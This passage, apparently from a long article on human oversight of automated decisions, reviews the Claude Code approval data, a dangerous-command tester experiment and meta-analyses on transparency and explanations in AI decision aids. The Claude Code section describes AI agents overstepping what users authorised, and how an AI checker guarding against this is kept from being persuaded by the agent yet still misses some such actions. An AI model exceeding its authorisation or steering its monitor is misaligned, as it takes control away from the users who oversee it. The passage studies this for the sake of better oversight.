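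Public evidence doesn't settle that question. The Conversation notes that the report cites six unnamed intelligence sources and that the Guardian's account used the same ones, so the two don't independently confirm each other. The 20-second figure may come from a single person, although +972's later article attributes it to "intelligence officers". It may apply only to the early part of the war, or leave out checks that other people made before or after. The basis of the 10% estimate is also uncertain. Timestamped approval logs, with a record of which files each officer opened, would resolve most of these uncertainties. Until someone outside the military can examine such logs, the account should be treated as serious testimony about how officers worked rather than as a measurement.

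### Approving what a software agent does

Developers of software agents usually have logs that cover uneventful decisions as well as disasters. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user saw the proposed command and could take as long as they liked to decide.

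Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and attributes their gradual loss of attention to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Neither number is a rate of overreliance, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful person might also approve nearly all of them.

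Users respond differently to plans than to single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections are surely not about safety, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. But a plan is also easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do, while a single command in the middle of a task may mean little without the steps around it. Reviewing one plan is also less tiring than reviewing a hundred commands.

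Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people notice danger. Partway through a session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on the screen. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

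By a rough calculation, the testers had some ability to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones but leaned heavily towards approval. If they refused 3% of ordinary requests, as real users do, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and a bias (c) of about −1.5. The students who directed uncrewed vehicles rejected over 70% of wrong advice, but they expected errors on a quarter of their missions and studied each recommendation as their main task.

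The testers were working on someone else's code and faced no real danger, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live customer database. The company also published these figures to support a product change. Its data from actual use points the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. This comparison is harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

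Many users had already stopped reviewing each step. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

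Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In other words, they move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show whether the interruptions came in time or stopped the right actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it would have given up earlier.

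Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic checker by default. The checker is another AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its designers hide the agent's account of what it is doing so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. When they included both that account and the results of earlier actions, the checker became worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

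An earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The company therefore still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

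A person also takes over when the agent gets stuck. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who may have reviewed nothing for hours, then has to judge actions that the agent proposed and the checker blocked. They would learn more from a short list of the blocked actions and the rule each one broke than from the next command alone.

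## What reviews that pool many experiments find

Records of real accidents have no comparison group, and many of the experiments described earlier had only a few dozen participants. Reviews try to overcome the problem of small samples by combining studies. A systematic review collects studies by stated rules and describes their results, while a meta-analysis also converts the results to a common scale and averages them.

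### Displays for operators

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched three databases for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. The search covered January 2000 to January 2021 and returned 1,714 records. Only 17 papers met their criteria, about half of them on military tasks, and they sorted these by what the operator had to do:

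| Operator's task | Papers | What more transparency did |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, with no change in workload |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear, since only one paper measured performance |

There is less evidence on how transparency affects response times than on how it affects decisions. Among the papers in which people responded to proposals, transparency lengthened response times in one, shortened them in two and made no difference in another.

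The position of the information on the screen also seems to matter. In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators watched a program start up a simulated plant, and those who had separate displays listing the program's actions noticed fewer deviations in the plant itself. In two other experiments by the same researchers, the main displays showed automatic activity beside the equipment concerned, and operators responded faster. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. A drone company would therefore do better to put the reason for a diversion on the map, next to the drone, than in a separate window.

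The review tallies whether each outcome improved, declined or stayed the same. It doesn't give an average effect, because many papers reported too few statistics to calculate one. The tally can't show how large the benefit is, and it gives an experiment with 10 people as much weight as one with 176. Twelve of the 17 papers used students or other people without experience of the job.

A tally can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate. Yet they cite the 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, and Tatasciore and colleagues report that people in that experiment rejected less of the wrong advice when the system was more transparent. Both descriptions could be right, because if most advice is correct, people who agree with it more often can make more correct decisions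 overall while also accepting more of the wrong advice.

An earlier review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) covered five experiments. It found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and in one experiment measurements of the operators' pupils suggested a higher mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues cite both reviews, and *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), to support the conclusion that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload.

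Rajabiyazdi is more sceptical in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. Her analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten small studies could easily miss a modest effect, so this does not show that transparency has none. But the favourable reviews are also weaker support than their number suggests, because they draw on a small and overlapping set of experiments. The word van de Merwe and colleagues use, "promising", seems about right.

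### AI decision aids in general

AI advice has been tested in many more experiments outside the control room, with less encouraging results. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 74 studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence information accounted for the differences between studies.

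A newer meta-analysis isolates the contribution of the explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All had separate groups of participants with and without explanations or AI help, and all involved choices that could be scored as right or wrong. Haag expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

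g = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people would gain about 5 points from advice with an explanation, and less than 1 of those points would come from the explanation.

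Even that may overstate the benefit. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, such as those with sound random assignment and full reporting, the added benefit was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero.

The type of explanation made little difference. The estimated effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the attribution estimate differed significantly from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so they are a poor reason to prefer attributions. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag set out to extend, also found only a small, non-significant added effect.

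### When people learn whether they were right

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. They suspected that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, and participants got no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

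They compared the results using the same measure as Haag but a stricter baseline, the better of the person and the AI alone:

| Conditions with explanations | Results pooled | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the model and the data. The interval for studies with feedback includes zero, so it is uncertain whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. The evidence that the rows differ is stronger. The data favoured models in which feedback mattered over models in which it didn't by 21 to 1. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

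This is a correlation between studies, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and experiments that provide it may also have easier tasks or more useful explanations. Haag's analysis can't test the idea either, because it excluded experiments that showed people explanations only after a task, as a lesson for the next one.

The idea fits the Australian vehicle experiments, in which students learned the right answer after every mission and the charts often helped. Drone supervisors rarely get such feedback at work, so the company would have to provide it in a simulator.

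### Four baselines, four answers

The two literatures disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they compare different things. Suppose the drone company tests its supervisors on 100 proposed diversions, with these results:

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 70 |
| Software alone | 85 |
| Supervisor with the software's advice | 80 |
| Supervisor with the advice and an explanation | 82 |

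Advice with an explanation leads to 2 more right decisions than advice alone, which is Haag's main comparison. It leads to 12 more than no help. But the team has failed by the standard of Vaccaro and colleagues, since the software alone would have made 3 more right decisions than the team did. Reviews of transparency compare a fuller display with a sparser one, so they would count the 2 additional right decisions from the explanation as a success.

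The right baseline depends on the company's alternatives. If the law or the chance of a rare disaster requires a supervisor, the company should compare displays. If it could let the drones decide for themselves, it also needs to know whether decisions are better with a supervisor than without one.

The explanations also differ. Engineers usually build a transparent display for one job, and it may show facts the operator would otherwise lack, such as a drone's planned path or remaining charge. Most of the explanations in the studies Haag pooled came from methods applied to a finished model, which can produce attributions for loans as easily as for medical scans. Haag interprets the uneven results through cognitive fit theory, which holds that information helps when its form suits the task and that people otherwise have to spend effort translating it. This interpretation is plausible, but the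 meta-analysis did not measure fit.

### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the effort needed to follow the explanation and the size of the bonus all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers.

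For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but checking a line that someone else has drawn takes seconds, because a wrong line must cross a wall somewhere. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help decisions only as far as they let a person verify the answer. It also argues that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation, which would explain many of the disappointing results.

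For the drone supervisor, the reasoning can be put as a rough inequality. A check is worth making if:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of diversions are wrong, a check reveals 80% of those, and a wrong diversion costs $500. The check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = $8 on average. If the supervisor's attention is worth $1 a second, because other drones are waiting, a 5-second check is worthwhile and a 15-second one isn't. If an update cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the saving falls to 80 cents, and even the 5-second check is no longer worthwhile. The people who studied the more reliable Recommender less closely may have been making a similar calculation. This calculation becomes dangerous when the person checking doesn't bear the consequences of a mistake. If the mistake could cause an injury valued at $50,000, the same check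 would save $80 even at the lower error rate.

On this account, explanations that look equally informative can also differ in how easily people can check them. A supervisor can check a stated wind speed against another drone's reading, but can't check the attribution "headwind 70%, parcel 20%, cold 10%". People could easily check the charts in the vehicle experiments against a map, but highlighted words in a hotel review don't show whether the writer stayed there.

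*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that no form of support was best on all of the several tasks tested, but that explanations written by a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words. A reader can check each step of a written logical argument, but can't check a written reason for predicting someone's income in the same way, however sensible it sounds.

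Easy checking doesn't explain everything. The vehicle charts made advice easier to check, but they didn't lead students to reject clearly more of the wrong advice, and Tatasciore and colleagues found that the charts also made students readier to agree. An explanation seems able to make advice easier to check while making people less inclined to check it.

### Advice as a hypothesis

Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, offer a possible reason. People facing a problem recall a few hypotheses and look for evidence to choose among them. They can keep only a small number in mind, and fewer when they are hurried or busy. AI advice makes one hypothesis the most prominent, and an explanation supporting the advice strengthens that hypothesis. The person may then search carefully, but only for evidence that bears on it.

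Suppose the drone reports that its battery is low because of a headwind. The supervisor opens the wind map, sees a headwind and accepts the diversion. The check confirms the headwind, but the supervisor never considers a faulty battery sensor, which the wind map could not reveal.

Pham and colleagues distinguish this from anchoring on the AI's answer. In their account, the harm occurs earlier, because people start comparing options without having thought of the alternatives. It follows that two operators could trust a system equally but rely on it differently because only one of them thought of another possibility. The account also predicts that the timing and content of an explanation will affect which alternatives people think of and what information they look for, even after researchers allow for trust, effort and deference to the machine.

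If they are right, a message should name the strongest alternative explanation and the evidence that would decide between the two. "Low charge: headwind or sensor fault. Compare battery temperature with Drone 4" does this in 12 words. A bare "80% likely" might make the supervisor more cautious but leaves out what else could be wrong. They also recommend that operators form their own judgement and think of at least one alternative before seeing the advice, which would be hard with only 12 seconds to veto.

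The paper proposes a theory and reports no new experiment. The pooled studies provide only a weak test of it, because many of them gave people two possible answers and kept both in view. In the vehicle task, for example, nobody had to remember that Plan B existed. A better test would give supervisors differently worded messages, ask them to list possible causes of a low battery, and record which instruments they looked at.

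### How many experiments had a deadline

We can learn little from this pooled evidence about decisions made in seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues sort their papers by the operator's task, Haag by type of explanation and risk of bias, and Berger and colleagues by feedback. None of the three reviews gives the number of experiments that set a time limit, or separate results for them. At least one of the 17 transparency papers, the NASA study of diverted airliners, put participants under time pressure. Some others used tasks with a built-in deadline, such as steering a drone away from a hazard.

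Haag's analysis measures only accuracy, so an explanation that raised scores slightly but tripled the reading time would count as an improvement, even though it could leave a supervisor with 12 seconds worse off. Tatasciore and Loft's experiment is more informative here than any of the averages because it varied both the display and the time limit. In that experiment, the fuller display did not make up for the lost time.
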